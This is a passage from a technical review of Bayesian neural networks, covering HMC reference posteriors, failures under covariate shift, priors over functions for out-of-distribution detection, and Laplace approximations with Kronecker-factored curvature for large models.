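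To check that the chains had converged, they compared the variation between chains with the variation within each chain. The standard statistic for this comparison, which is 1 when the chains are indistinguishable, was below 1.1 for 91 percent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 percent on the film reviews. It was very large for some individual weights, so the chains had not explored the same regions of weight space. This is less of a concern because many weight settings compute the same function, but no diagnostic can rule out important regions that all three chains missed.

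The table compares HMC with cheaper methods. "Agreement" is the share of images on which a method predicts the same class as HMC. For HMC itself, it is the agreement between one chain and the other two. The corrupted images have the 16 kinds of distortion from the benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, and their results are averaged over all intensities. The two Langevin methods add noise to mini-batch training, and the second also uses momentum and repeatedly raises and lowers the step size.

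| Method | Accuracy, clean | Agreement, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Variational, independent weights | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Langevin | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Langevin, momentum and cycles | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% | 80.9% |

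On clean images, the Bayesian posterior at $T=1$ clearly beat ordinary training in accuracy. It also beat a large ensemble and had the best log-likelihood. The poor results of 2020 therefore do not show that such a network's posterior predicts badly. The posterior's 89.6 percent accuracy was still lower than the 92.2 percent that Wenzel and colleagues got from one similar network trained with data augmentation, which HMC could not use.

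All methods except the single network were slightly underconfident on clean images. The ensemble and variational inference were the best calibrated, ahead of HMC. HMC's worse calibration is consistent with the theory, which guarantees calibration only if the prior and likelihood are right.

Most individual networks in the HMC sample were overconfident. For some test images, one weight setting gave the true class a probability near 1 and another gave it a probability near 0, and only their average was reasonable. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that this is why the width of the prior made little difference in their tests. A wide prior gives more weight to confident networks, but when the networks are already confident, making them more confident hardly changes their average.

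The score for detecting unfamiliar images was the averaged confidence in the predicted class. HMC's accurate posterior did slightly better than the ensemble, with an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.853 on photographs from CIFAR-100 and 0.881 against 0.853 on house numbers. A specialised detector based on distances between features reached 0.882 on CIFAR-100 and 0.991 on house numbers, where HMC was far worse.

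These samples also let researchers test directly whether ensembles are Bayesian. On clean images, the ensemble agreed with HMC as often as the simpler Langevin method did, and more often than variational inference with independent weights. Judged by their predictions, ensembles are at least as close to the posterior as some methods that are called Bayesian. On corrupted images, however, the ensemble and HMC predicted different classes for about a fifth of the images.

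### A competition to match the posterior

The HMC samples became the reference for a competition at NeurIPS 2021. Entrants had to match HMC's predictions as closely as they could with far less computation. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, Lotfi and colleagues, 2022) reports hundreds of submissions and notes that all the winning entries combined several optima.

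*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) presents a later version of the winning method and lists the scores. The winner predicted the same class as HMC for 78.7 percent of the CIFAR-10 test cases and 88.4 percent of the medical images. The second and third entries agreed with HMC on 77.8 and 77.3 percent of the CIFAR-10 cases. The average total variation distance between the winner's predictions and HMC's on CIFAR-10, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between class probabilities, was 0.198.

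The competition tests approximations more directly than an accuracy benchmark does, because a method cannot score well through errors in the posterior that happen to improve accuracy. But a method scores well for matching HMC even where HMC's forecasts are poor, as they were on corrupted images.

### Inputs that never vary in training

HMC was six percentage points more accurate than the single network on clean images, but it lost this lead on corrupted images and was less accurate than the single network at high corruption intensities. Under the strongest pixelation, which still left the images recognisable to a person, HMC's accuracy was 44 percent and the single network's was 69 percent. Every other approximate method in the table was more accurate than HMC on corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the good results of Bayesian methods on such data "may be a sign of *poor*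 posterior approximation".

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found an explanation. The pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black, with value zero, in every training image. Call such a pixel's weight into some hidden unit $v$, and all the other weights $w'$. Since the network always multiplies $v$ by zero, the likelihood does not depend on it. If the prior treats $v$ as independent of the rest, then

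$$p(v,w'\mid D)\propto p(D\mid w')\,p(w')\,p(v)$$

and the posterior of $v$ is just its prior. Each posterior sample contains a random value for $v$, however many images the network has seen. The most probable value of $v$ is the peak of the prior, which is zero. Ordinary training with weight decay finds that value because the penalty pushes down any weight that does not improve the fit.

Suppose 50 pixels are always zero in training and each weight has a prior variance of 1. If a test image has all 50 pixels set to 1, they add the sum of 50 independent random weights to a hidden unit's input. That sum has a variance of 50, or a standard deviation of 7.1. With the most probable weights, which are zero for these pixels, nothing is added. The networks in the experiments had a prior variance of 1/100, which would reduce the added variance to 0.5. But one of the tests used pixel noise with a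 standard deviation of 3, and 50 such pixels would add a variance of about 4.5.

One might hope that averaging over many weight settings cancels the disturbance, since its mean is zero. It does in a model that is linear in its weights, where the average prediction equals the prediction of the most probable weights. In a deeper network it need not, because a ReLU passes on positive disturbances and blocks negative ones. Take a classifier with activation

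$$a=4-\sum_{j=1}^{10}\psi(h_j)$$

where each hidden sum $h_j$ is $-1$ on a clean image. All ten ReLUs are off and class 1 gets a probability of 0.98. If the 50 pixels add a standard deviation of 7.1 to every $h_j$, each ReLU outputs 2.3 on average, and the average activation falls to about $-19$. About 97 percent of the weight settings now prefer class 2, so the averaged forecast is confidently wrong, while the most probable weights still give the right answer.

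#### Any direction the data leave out

If the training inputs all satisfy some linear equation, as they do when a pixel is always black, the corresponding combination of first-layer weights has the same posterior distribution as its prior. Izmailov and colleagues prove this for Gaussian priors with the same variance on all first-layer weights and biases. They extend the result to convolutional networks, where the equation has to hold for every small patch of the images.

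In the simplest example, the two-weight model, the training input $x$ always equals 1, the same constant that multiplies $w_0$, so $w_0-w_1$ keeps its prior and the error bar grows away from $x=1$. The same mechanism widened MacKay's error bars outside his data and ruins the forecasts of these image classifiers. Their uncertainty does grow away from the data, but in directions unrelated to the class of an image. The posterior gives non-negligible probability to a corner pixel deciding whether a digit is a 3 or an 8, because the prior allows it and no training image rules it out.

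The experiments support this account. In the HMC samples, the first-layer weights along directions in which the training images hardly vary had almost exactly their prior distribution, while ordinary training had set them close to zero. When Izmailov and colleagues added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions of least variation, only the Bayesian network's accuracy dropped. The two networks were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. Rotations and similar changes, which mostly preserve the linear relations between pixels, did much less damage than noise.

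Fog and changes in brightness reduced one Bayesian version of a convolutional network for MNIST to random guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90 percent accuracy. Calibration also worsened. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian networks had better average log-likelihood and calibration error than a single network, but did much worse than an ensemble when the corruption was strong. For two corruptions at the highest intensity, they did worse than the single network on both measures.

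Very small training sets should cause the same problem, because 50 MNIST images can span at most 50 of the 784 pixel directions. With 50 images, HMC reached 53.4 percent accuracy and ordinary training reached 66.4 percent. With 1,000 images, the two were equal at about 90 percent. In Rasmussen's 1995 tests, HMC had done especially well on the smallest training sets, but those problems had few input variables, so even a small sample covered most directions.

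The explanation also accounts for the robustness of the approximations. An ensemble averages several networks trained with weight decay, which all have small weights in the unused directions. Variational inference with independent weights makes $w_0-w_1$ as precise as $w_0+w_1$. This equal precision, a serious fault in the gap tests, protects the forecast here. It does not protect against a pixel that is always exactly zero, because the variational objective leaves that pixel's weight at its prior too.

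### A prior that follows the data

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues had closed the gap to ordinary training on noisy MNIST digits by lowering the temperature to $T=10^{-3}$. When Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested $T=10^{-2}$, it helped against some kinds of noise but hurt on other corruptions, and improved results little overall. Priors with heavier tails did not solve the problem either.

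They proposed instead to make the prior narrow in the directions that the data leave out. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, centred at zero, the weights into each first-layer unit get the prior

$$\mathcal N(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\varepsilon I)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance $s^2$, the prior variance of the weights is $\alpha s^2+\varepsilon$, which is only $\varepsilon$ where the inputs never vary. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the 50 pixels in the example add a standard deviation of 0.07 to the hidden unit instead of 7.1. This prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

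It considerably improved the robustness of a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, to about the level of an ensemble. However, the Bayesian network still did worse than an ordinarily trained one on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and the convolutional network on MNIST needed a further prior that constrains the sum of the weights in each filter.

The new prior also failed when ten added pixels revealed the class during training but not during testing. A fully connected network reached 90.8 percent accuracy with the ordinary Gaussian prior and 87.0 percent with the new one. The added pixels varied a lot in training, so the new prior gave them large weights.

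This repair makes the model treat whatever was constant in training as irrelevant, and Izmailov and colleagues do not measure the harm this could do if the repair were used generally. The assumption is correct for the edges of handwritten digit images, but it could be badly wrong for a medical scanner that starts to show a structure absent from all earlier images, and the network's uncertainty would hardly change. The relevance vector machine similarly assumed that the function was flat wherever nobody had measured it. Whether a network should become less certain when inputs vary in a new direction depends on what that direction means, which the network cannot learn from the training inputs.

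"What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?" found no strong evidence that standard Gaussian priors are bad. Its accuracy and log-likelihood results on film reviews and clean photographs supported that conclusion. Changing the prior hardly affected those results, but it mattered a great deal on corrupted images.

### Whether approximate networks update like Bayesian models

So far the tests compared forecasts from a single training run. A Bayesian model also has to change its forecasts in a consistent way as data arrive. It must reach the same posterior whether it receives the data all at once or in batches, with each posterior serving as the prior for the next batch. Its current forecast must also equal the average of its future forecasts, if it imagines the next observation $y$ according to its own beliefs:

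$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p(y\mid D)}\bigl[p(y^*\mid D,y)\bigr]=p(y^*\mid D)$$

Someone with a uniform prior on a coin's bias gives heads a probability of 1/2 at first, 2/3 after seeing one head and 1/3 after one tail. The average of 2/3 and 1/3 is 1/2, which matches the initial forecast, as required. If the forecast moved to 0.9 after a head and 0.2 after a tail, the forecaster would expect to hold a probability of 0.55 after the first flip, which is inconsistent with stating 0.5 now.

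*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?* (Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth, 2025) tested whether Bayesian neural networks update and predict as a Bayesian model should, using artificial regression problems and real images. Variational inference, the Laplace approximation and two methods based on mini-batch training all failed. They updated inconsistently, forgot old data when new data arrived in sequence, and violated the predictive coherence expected of a Bayesian model.

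The two-weight model shows how forgetting can happen. Suppose the hundred measurements at $x=1$ average 0, and a hundred later measurements at $x=0$ average 1. The exact posterior given both batches predicts 0.98 at $x=0$ and 0.01 at $x=1$. Variational inference with independent weights, applied to one batch after the other, retains from the first batch only that $w_0$ and $w_1$ are each close to zero, and loses the information that the batch determined their sum. The second batch then raises $w_0$ to 0.50 and leaves $w_1$ at zero. This moves the prediction at $x=1$ from 0 to 0.50, with a stated error bar of 0.12, even though the hundred measurements there averaged 0.

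Pituk and colleagues therefore advise caution in treating these networks as true Bayesian models, especially for tasks such as active learning, where each prediction determines which data to collect next. MacKay's criteria for choosing measurements assume that each new measurement updates the posterior according to Bayes' theorem.

A network can pass these tests and still be miscalibrated. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) stresses that the averaging property holds for data from the model's own prior predictive distribution, so even a model with a bad prior can have it. Failing the tests is more informative, because it proves that the approximation deviates from Bayes' theorem, whatever the prior.

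Researchers have applied the same test to networks that don't use a posterior over weights. A prior-fitted network trains on many data sets simulated from a prior and learns to output the predictive distribution directly for a new data set. In a first exploration, *Position* (2025) found that such networks' predictions became slightly too certain over the first few imagined observations and were roughly coherent after that.

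### Cheaper samplers

Most researchers can't run HMC at the scale of 2021, and later work has looked for better starting points for the sampler. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* begins with an ensemble of ordinary networks, each trained until its validation error stops improving. It then runs a separate chain from each network with a sampler that moves through weight space at constant energy. The chains are easy to spread over several processors because they run independently and need a predictable amount of computation.

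*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) describes a typical set-up for the UCI regression problems. Each network has three hidden layers of 16 units and about 700 parameters. Each of ten chains takes 50,000 tuning steps, then 10,000 more to collect 1,000 weight settings. The total is 600,000 passes through the training data, close to the 500,000 that Neal needed for the robot arm, but for a network with nearly nine times as many parameters. The 2026 paper studies versions of the sampler that use batches of 256 examples, because full passes through large data sets require too much computation. Accurate sampling has become much easier for small networks, but there is still no routine method for large ones.

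A sampling chain that starts at a trained network tends to stay near it. Kobialka et al. (2025), in *Approximate Posteriors in Neural Networks*, ran these chains far longer than earlier studies and argue that staying close to the starting point is not in itself a disadvantage. This is consistent with the HMC results on clean images, where a single chain produced nearly the full variety of predictions.

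It is less clear that sampling around each optimum is worthwhile. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen et al., 2025) compared ensembles of ordinary networks with ensembles of approximate Bayesian networks, over several data sets, architectures and approximations. Once the ensembles were large enough, the ordinary ones consistently did better on data like the training data. The Bayesian ensembles did better on measures of performance outside the training distribution, but the same networks performed somewhat worse within it.

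## Priors over functions and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, 2018 to 2026

Even with accurate posterior samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a Bayesian network was far worse than a specialised detector at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) offered an explanation in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. They argue that even exact inference makes a network uncertain about unfamiliar inputs only if its prior over functions produces that uncertainty, and that the priors of common architectures often do not.

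They also object to the common practice of testing a new approximation on a detection benchmark, which suggests that the exact posterior would do well there. If nobody knows how well the exact posterior detects unfamiliar inputs, a good detection score is no evidence of a good approximation.

### When posterior samples disagree

D'Angelo and Henning call an input unfamiliar if it is improbable or impossible under $p(x)$, the distribution of the training inputs. Epistemic uncertainty can detect such inputs if the functions that fit the data agree at familiar inputs and disagree at unfamiliar ones. The data make the functions agree at familiar inputs, but Bayes' theorem does not guarantee that they disagree elsewhere.

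Their counterexample is a model that contains only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. Suppose $g$ is 0 everywhere, $h$ is 1 everywhere and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. After 20 measurements generated from $g$, the odds against $h$ are typically about 22,000 to one. The epistemic error bar is then 0.007 at every input, however far it is from the nearest measurement.

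A neural network can represent far more than two functions, and people often take this flexibility as a reason to expect disagreement away from the data. But the disagreement depends on how the prior divides probability among those functions. For a Gaussian process with prior covariance function $C$, the epistemic variance at a new input $x$ is

$$\sigma_w^2(x)=C(x,x)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}b_i(x)\,C(x,x_i)$$

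where the coefficients $b_i(x)$ depend on the inputs and the noise level. The first term is the prior variance, and the sum is the part that the data remove. With the squared-exponential covariance, the prior variance is the same everywhere and the sum is close to zero unless a training input lies near $x$. The variance is therefore low only near the data.

An infinitely wide ReLU network lacks both properties. With one input, one hidden layer and a variance of 1 for the weights and biases (scaled by width, as Neal prescribed), its prior variance is $1.5+x^2/2$, which grows with distance from the origin. The table shows what one measurement at $x=10$, with noise variance 0.01, does to the error bars:

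| Input $x$ | −10 | 0 | 10 (the datum) | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error bar before the measurement | 7.18 | 1.22 | 7.18 | 14.20 |
| Error bar after the measurement | 7.17 | 1.16 | 0.10 | 1.22 |

The inputs 0 and 20 are equally far from the measurement, but it removes 11 percent of the variance at 0 and 99 percent at 20. A detector with a threshold of 2 would flag $-10$ and accept 0 and 20. A squared-exponential process with prior variance 1 and a length-scale of 1 would have an error bar of 1.00 at all three inputs.

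### Exact inference on small problems

To rule out approximation errors, D'Angelo and Henning used regression problems for which a Gaussian process gives the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network. One problem had 20 training points from two clusters, centred at $(-2,-2)$ and $(2,2)$. With a squared-exponential covariance, the epistemic uncertainty was low at the clusters and high everywhere else. The infinitely wide ReLU network also learned the task, but its uncertainty did not match the locations of the clusters. Networks of cosine units and networks of Gaussian bumps both came close to the squared-exponential pattern, but the uncertainty of the Gaussian networks fell towards the edge of the plot, where the prior places few bumps.

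They then sampled finite networks with HMC, using five chains and 1,000 weight settings. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty resembled that of the corresponding infinite network. On a second problem, with 50 points on two concentric rings, only the squared-exponential process and the network of bumps gave high uncertainty in the centre and between the rings. Treating the two-cluster problem as classification gave similar results.

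Foong and colleagues had found that a ReLU network's exact uncertainty was much higher between two clusters of data than at them. The two findings are compatible, because error bars can grow in a gap without consistently growing with distance from the data. A detector needs uncertainty that does grow consistently with distance, since it has to rank all inputs on one scale.

Uncertainty away from the training data depends on the prior over weights as well as the architecture. D'Angelo and Henning ran HMC on the same network with two Gaussian priors, dividing the variance by the network's width in only one of them. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from it was very different. A user could not have chosen between the priors by comparing accuracy on test data.

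### The same priors on images

The evidence from images is much less favourable to the squared-exponential prior. D'Angelo and Henning split the MNIST digits into five pairs, such as 0 and 1, and trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 images of one pair at a time, treating the labels as the numbers $-1$ and 1. The unfamiliar images were the other eight digits or pictures of clothing. These are averages over the five pairs:

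| Prior | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential, length-scale 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Squared-exponential, length-scale 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Squared-exponential, length-scale 10 | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| Infinitely wide ReLU network | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Infinitely wide network of cosine units, weight variance 100 | 99.0% | 0.895 | 0.973 |

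The ReLU prior, which had failed on two-dimensional inputs, detected images of clothing better than any of the squared-exponential priors. On the other digits, results varied by about 0.06 between pairs, so the small differences between most priors there mean little.

D'Angelo and Henning trace this to the squared-exponential covariance, which measures distance pixel by pixel. By this measure, some unfamiliar images are closer to the training images than some correctly drawn test digits are. A short length-scale makes the model uncertain about those test digits, and a long one makes it confident about the unfamiliar images, so no length-scale avoids both errors.

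This result does not contradict the theoretical argument, which is only that exact inference does not guarantee detection. The experiment does weaken the suggestion that ReLU priors cause poor detection on images. It also shows that a benchmark with two kinds of unfamiliar image can establish little. D'Angelo and Henning searched two-dimensional slices of the pixel space for the points where the ReLU network was least uncertain, and the images they found hardly looked like digits. They propose reversing the usual test by drawing inputs from the regions of low uncertainty and checking whether they resemble the training data.

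### A model of labels is not a model of inputs

A deeper objection, whatever the prior, is that a network that predicts labels does not model how common an input is. A Bayesian classifier averages the probability of a label given the input, as MacKay proposed in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*.

Adding a model of the inputs does not change this by itself. Let $\phi$ be the parameters of a distribution over inputs, and let the prior treat $\phi$ and the network's weights $w$ as independent. Given inputs $x_n$ and labels $t_n$, the posterior splits into two factors:

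$$p(\phi,w\mid D)\;\propto\;\Bigl[p(\phi)\prod_n p(x_n\mid\phi)\Bigr]\Bigl[p(w)\prod_n p(t_n\mid x_n,w)\Bigr]$$

The label forecast depends only on the second factor, so the forecast for a new image would stay the same even if a million more unlabeled images could determine $p(x)$ almost perfectly.

Label uncertainty can therefore be high for a familiar input and low for an unfamiliar one. For a classifier that sorts lemons from limes and has seen only oval fruit, an oval fruit that is half yellow and half green is familiar but hard to label. A banana is unfamiliar, but if the prior allows only colour to matter, every plausible weight setting will classify it as a lemon with high confidence. If the prior lets shape matter too, the training data do not determine the effect of shape, so different weight settings may give different predictions. The two priors fit the training fruit equally well.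 In the experiments on covariate shift, pixels that never varied in training corresponded to shape, and the resulting variation in predictions made forecasts worse for images that did have a correct label.

A suitable prior can link the two kinds of uncertainty. D'Angelo and Henning point out that, for a squared-exponential process, the sum subtracted from the prior variance to account for the data resembles a kernel density estimate, a smoothed count of the training inputs near $x$. They therefore describe the epistemic uncertainty as roughly a constant minus $p(x)$. Williams and colleagues had instead found a variance inversely proportional to the density. Both relations appear in the model of separate bins, where a bin with $n$ measurements has variance $1/(\alpha+\beta n)$. This is roughly inversely proportional to $n$ when $\beta n$ is much larger than $\alpha$, and close to $1/\alpha-\beta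 n/\alpha^2$ when $\beta n$ is much smaller. The variance falls as $n$ rises, so ranking bins by their error bars is the same as ranking them by how few data they contain. That ranking is enough for detection, and it works because the prior treats every bin as unrelated to the others.

Such a prior also prevents the model from generalising beyond the data. D'Angelo and Henning fitted 35 noisy points from a sine curve, covering about two periods, with a squared-exponential covariance and with a periodic one. The periodic prior reduced the squared error on test data from 0.029 to 0.014 and raised the log evidence from −27.6 to −23.5. Under MacKay's method for comparing models, that is a factor of roughly 58 in its favour. But the periodic prior's error bars stay small arbitrarily far from the data, because every distant input has the same position in the cycle as some input in the training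 region. These error bars are useless for detecting distant inputs, yet they are correct because the true function is periodic. Good calibration far from the data can therefore require error bars that do not grow.

One might answer that a detector should use a separate model from the one that makes the forecasts. The periodic example supports this, because no single prior in it gives both the best predictions and a warning that an input is new.

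### Inference over functions

Williams and colleagues had recommended choosing a covariance function first and looking for weights to match it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, put a version of this advice into practice for networks with trainable hidden units. The user picks a prior over functions, such as a Gaussian process, and the network supplies only the approximate posterior. Training minimises

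$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(f)\,\|\,p(f)\bigr)-\mathbb E_q[\log p(D\mid f)]$$

which is the usual variational objective with functions $f$ in place of weights.

Comparing two distributions over functions looks impossible, since a function has infinitely many values. Sun and colleagues prove that the divergence equals the largest value, or more exactly the supremum, that one can get by comparing the distributions at a finite set of inputs $X$:

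$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(f)\,\|\,p(f)\bigr)=\sup_X\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(f_X)\,\|\,p(f_X)\bigr)$$

Here $f_X$ stands for the function's values at the inputs in $X$.

Unlike the ordinary objective over weights, this objective has a term that can create uncertainty where there are no labels. Suppose that $X$ includes a distant input at which the prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independent of the values at the training inputs. If the network's error bar there is 0.1, the divergence at that input is 1.8 nats, and there is no label there for a better fit to offset it. Training therefore pushes the error bar back towards 1.

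The method's results depend on which inputs are in $X$. Sun and colleagues first searched for the inputs with the largest divergence, as the formula suggests, but the networks generalised poorly. The divergence tends to be largest near the training data, where the posterior has moved furthest from the prior, so nothing made the network follow the prior elsewhere. They then combined random training inputs with random inputs from the region where they wanted predictions. If $X$ contains all the training inputs, the objective is a valid lower bound on the log evidence, and raising it brings the network closer to the true posterior at the chosen inputs.

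On 20 points from the curve $y=x^3$, predictions from ordinary variational inference changed drastically with the size of the network. The function-space method gave consistent predictions for the larger networks. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units and independent Gaussian weights still could not produce varied enough functions, as expected from the theorems of Foong and colleagues. Sun and colleagues also report that the function-space method outperformed competing methods on small and large regression problems and achieved the best results at the time on a sequential decision benchmark.

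The divergence can still be infinite, for instance if the prior gives zero probability to the functions that a network can compute. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* by taking the prior from a network of the same architecture. The divergence between functions is then at most the divergence between the weights, which is finite.

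To make the computation fast enough for large networks, Rudner and colleagues use MacKay's linear approximation, which makes the outputs at the inputs in $X$ jointly Gaussian. The divergence between two Gaussians has a simple formula. At each training step, the program draws several sets of "context points", computes the divergence on each and uses the largest. Even the linear approximation requires a lot of computation for millions of weights, so they apply it in full only to the last layer and represent the earlier layers by a single random draw.

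They report that the method beat a wide range of Bayesian and other methods in accuracy, robustness to shifted data and detection of shifted inputs, and that it did well on a medical diagnosis task. Their plots of two low-dimensional problems show high uncertainty far from the data. However, the linear approximation is most accurate when the variances of the weights are small, so it may be less accurate with a prior meant to be very uncertain. They also call their estimate of the supremum crude.

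D'Angelo and Henning object to earlier methods of this kind because someone has to specify the set of inputs on which the prior should hold. The same objection applies here. They extend it to methods that adjust the weight prior to match a chosen Gaussian process, and name work by Tran and colleagues and the "ridgelet prior" of Matsubara and colleagues. The ridgelet prior reproduces the chosen process on a bounded region, but nothing ensures that it does so outside that region.

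With one or two inputs, random points can cover the region of interest. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, and choosing those values at random produces images of noise. A network that has learned to be uncertain about noise may still be confident about a photograph of a house number. The user can take context points from other collections of photographs, but this comes close to training the network on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Good detection then depends partly on how closely those examples resemble the inputs that turn up later.

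### Distances between features

D'Angelo and Henning suggest that a squared-exponential covariance might work on images if it used a better measure of similarity than pixel comparison. A natural candidate is the distance between features, the outputs of a network's last hidden layer. A Gaussian process on these features returns to its prior uncertainty when an input's features are far from those of the training images.

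Ordinary training gives no reason for this to happen. A layer may discard any difference that does not help to separate the training classes. In the fruit example, the features could record colour alone, and a banana would land in the middle of the lemons. Distance-aware networks try to prevent this with constraints on the layers. Take a residual layer, which adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input, so that $h(x)=x+g(x)$. If $\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert\le c\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$ for some $c<1$, the triangle inequality gives

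$$(1-c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\;\le\;\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\;\le\;(1+c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Different inputs then always receive different features. A program can enforce the condition by scaling down the layer's weights whenever they grow too large.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With ten such layers and $c=0.5$, the distance between two inputs may shrink to a thousandth of its original value or grow by a factor of 58. The guarantee also applies to pixel distance, which had failed on the digits. A useful network has to ignore some pixel differences, such as those caused by a digit's exact position, and keep others, but the inequality doesn't distinguish between them.

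Detectors that use feature distances have had mixed results in benchmarks, and they can only reveal changes that affect the features.

### Detection from small training sets

Epistemic uncertainty should matter most when data are scarce. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained networks on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits and tested whether the networks could detect images of clothing, Japanese characters, characters from 50 alphabets and letters in unusual fonts. For CIFAR-10, they used 5,000 photographs and a network pretrained on ImageNet, and centred the prior on its pretrained weights. The unfamiliar images in that test were house numbers, CIFAR-100 photographs, scenes and textures.

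The Bayesian networks used variational inference with independent Gaussian weights, and each forecast averaged 500 draws. Raina and Schmah compared them with single networks on four scores:

- the entropy of the class probabilities
- the largest logit (a logit is a class output before the softmax)
- the distance from the input's logits to those of its $k$th nearest training image
- a version of this distance that also takes account of the classes of the neighbours

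For the last three, the Bayesian version averages the logits over the draws and then computes the score as usual. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the four kinds of unfamiliar image, first for the single network and then for the Bayesian one:

| Score | MNIST, 500 | MNIST, 1,000 | MNIST, 5,000 | CIFAR-10, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.47 / 0.86 | 0.73 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.91 |
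| Largest logit | 0.41 / 0.89 | 0.50 / 0.94 | 0.76 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.93 |
| Neighbour distance | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.82 / 0.81 |
| Neighbour distance with classes | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.91 |

The Bayesian network did better than the single network in most comparisons, and by a wide margin for entropy and the largest logit on MNIST. With the plain neighbour distance, the two scored about the same, and the single network was slightly ahead in two of the four columns. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian entropy score was higher for all four kinds of unfamiliar image, but only by 0.003 to 0.011, too small a difference to distinguish from chance without repeated training runs.

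Part of the advantage on MNIST may come from a better classifier. With 500 digits, the Bayesian network was 92.6 percent accurate and the single network 84.2 percent. With 5,000 digits, the gap in accuracy was less than one percentage point, but a large difference in detection remained. The single networks were also poor detectors. With 500 digits, the entropy score had an AUROC of 0.145 on the characters from 50 alphabets, so the network was usually more confident about those characters than about digits. An ensemble of ordinary networks would have been a fairer comparison, because it also averages many predictions. Without one, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of a posterior from the benefit of averaging.

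On MNIST, Raina and Schmah multiplied the divergence from the prior by 0.1, which gives the data more influence than it would have under Bayes' theorem, much as a cold posterior does.

Error rates were still high. With thresholds that caught 95 percent of the unfamiliar images, the best score on MNIST with 1,000 training images wrongly flagged 20 percent of the familiar digits on average, and the best on CIFAR-10 wrongly flagged 28 percent of the familiar photographs.

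The scores with the best averages were the largest logit and the neighbour distance with classes, both computed from averaged logits. Neither uses the disagreement between draws, and the neighbour distance uses information about the training inputs that a label forecast lacks. Mutual information, which does measure disagreement, reached 0.90 on MNIST with 1,000 images, slightly below entropy. On CIFAR-10 it fell to 0.69, while entropy scored 0.91. Raina and Schmah attribute the low score to the simple Gaussian prior they used for CIFAR-10, whereas their MNIST prior mixed two Gaussians. They may be right, but they did not test the effect of the prior separately, and the architecture, the images and the use of a pretrained network also differed between the two experiments.

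## Laplace approximations and Bayesian adapters in large pretrained models, 2021 to 2026

Few users of a large pretrained network have the compute to retrain it with a prior over functions or to sample its weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). MacKay's Laplace approximation requires neither, because it works on an already trained network. The only additional quantity it needs is the Hessian, which had 9,409 entries for MacKay's 97 weights and would have $4.9\times10^{19}$ for a language model with 7 billion weights.

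### Shrinking the Hessian

Modern versions first replace the data's part of the Hessian with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix,

$$\sum_n J(x_n)^{\mathsf T}\Lambda_n J(x_n)$$

where $J(x_n)$ holds the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to the weights, and $\Lambda_n$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to those outputs. This leaves out the second derivatives of the network itself, which are expensive to compute. The matrix is still as large as the Hessian, so a further approximation has to shrink it.

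The most common choice is the Kronecker factorisation. It treats different layers as independent but keeps some of the correlations within each layer. If $a$ is the vector of values entering a layer and $g$ is the gradient at its outputs, the gradient for the weight from input $i$ to output $j$ is $a_ig_j$. The layer's block of the matrix therefore contains averages of products such as $a_ia_kg_jg_l$, and the factorisation replaces each of them with a product of two averages:

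$$\mathbb E\left[aa^{\mathsf T}\otimes gg^{\mathsf T}\right]\approx\mathbb E\left[aa^{\mathsf T}\right]\otimes\mathbb E\left[gg^{\mathsf T}\right]$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has $10^{12}$ entries and the two factors together have 2 million.

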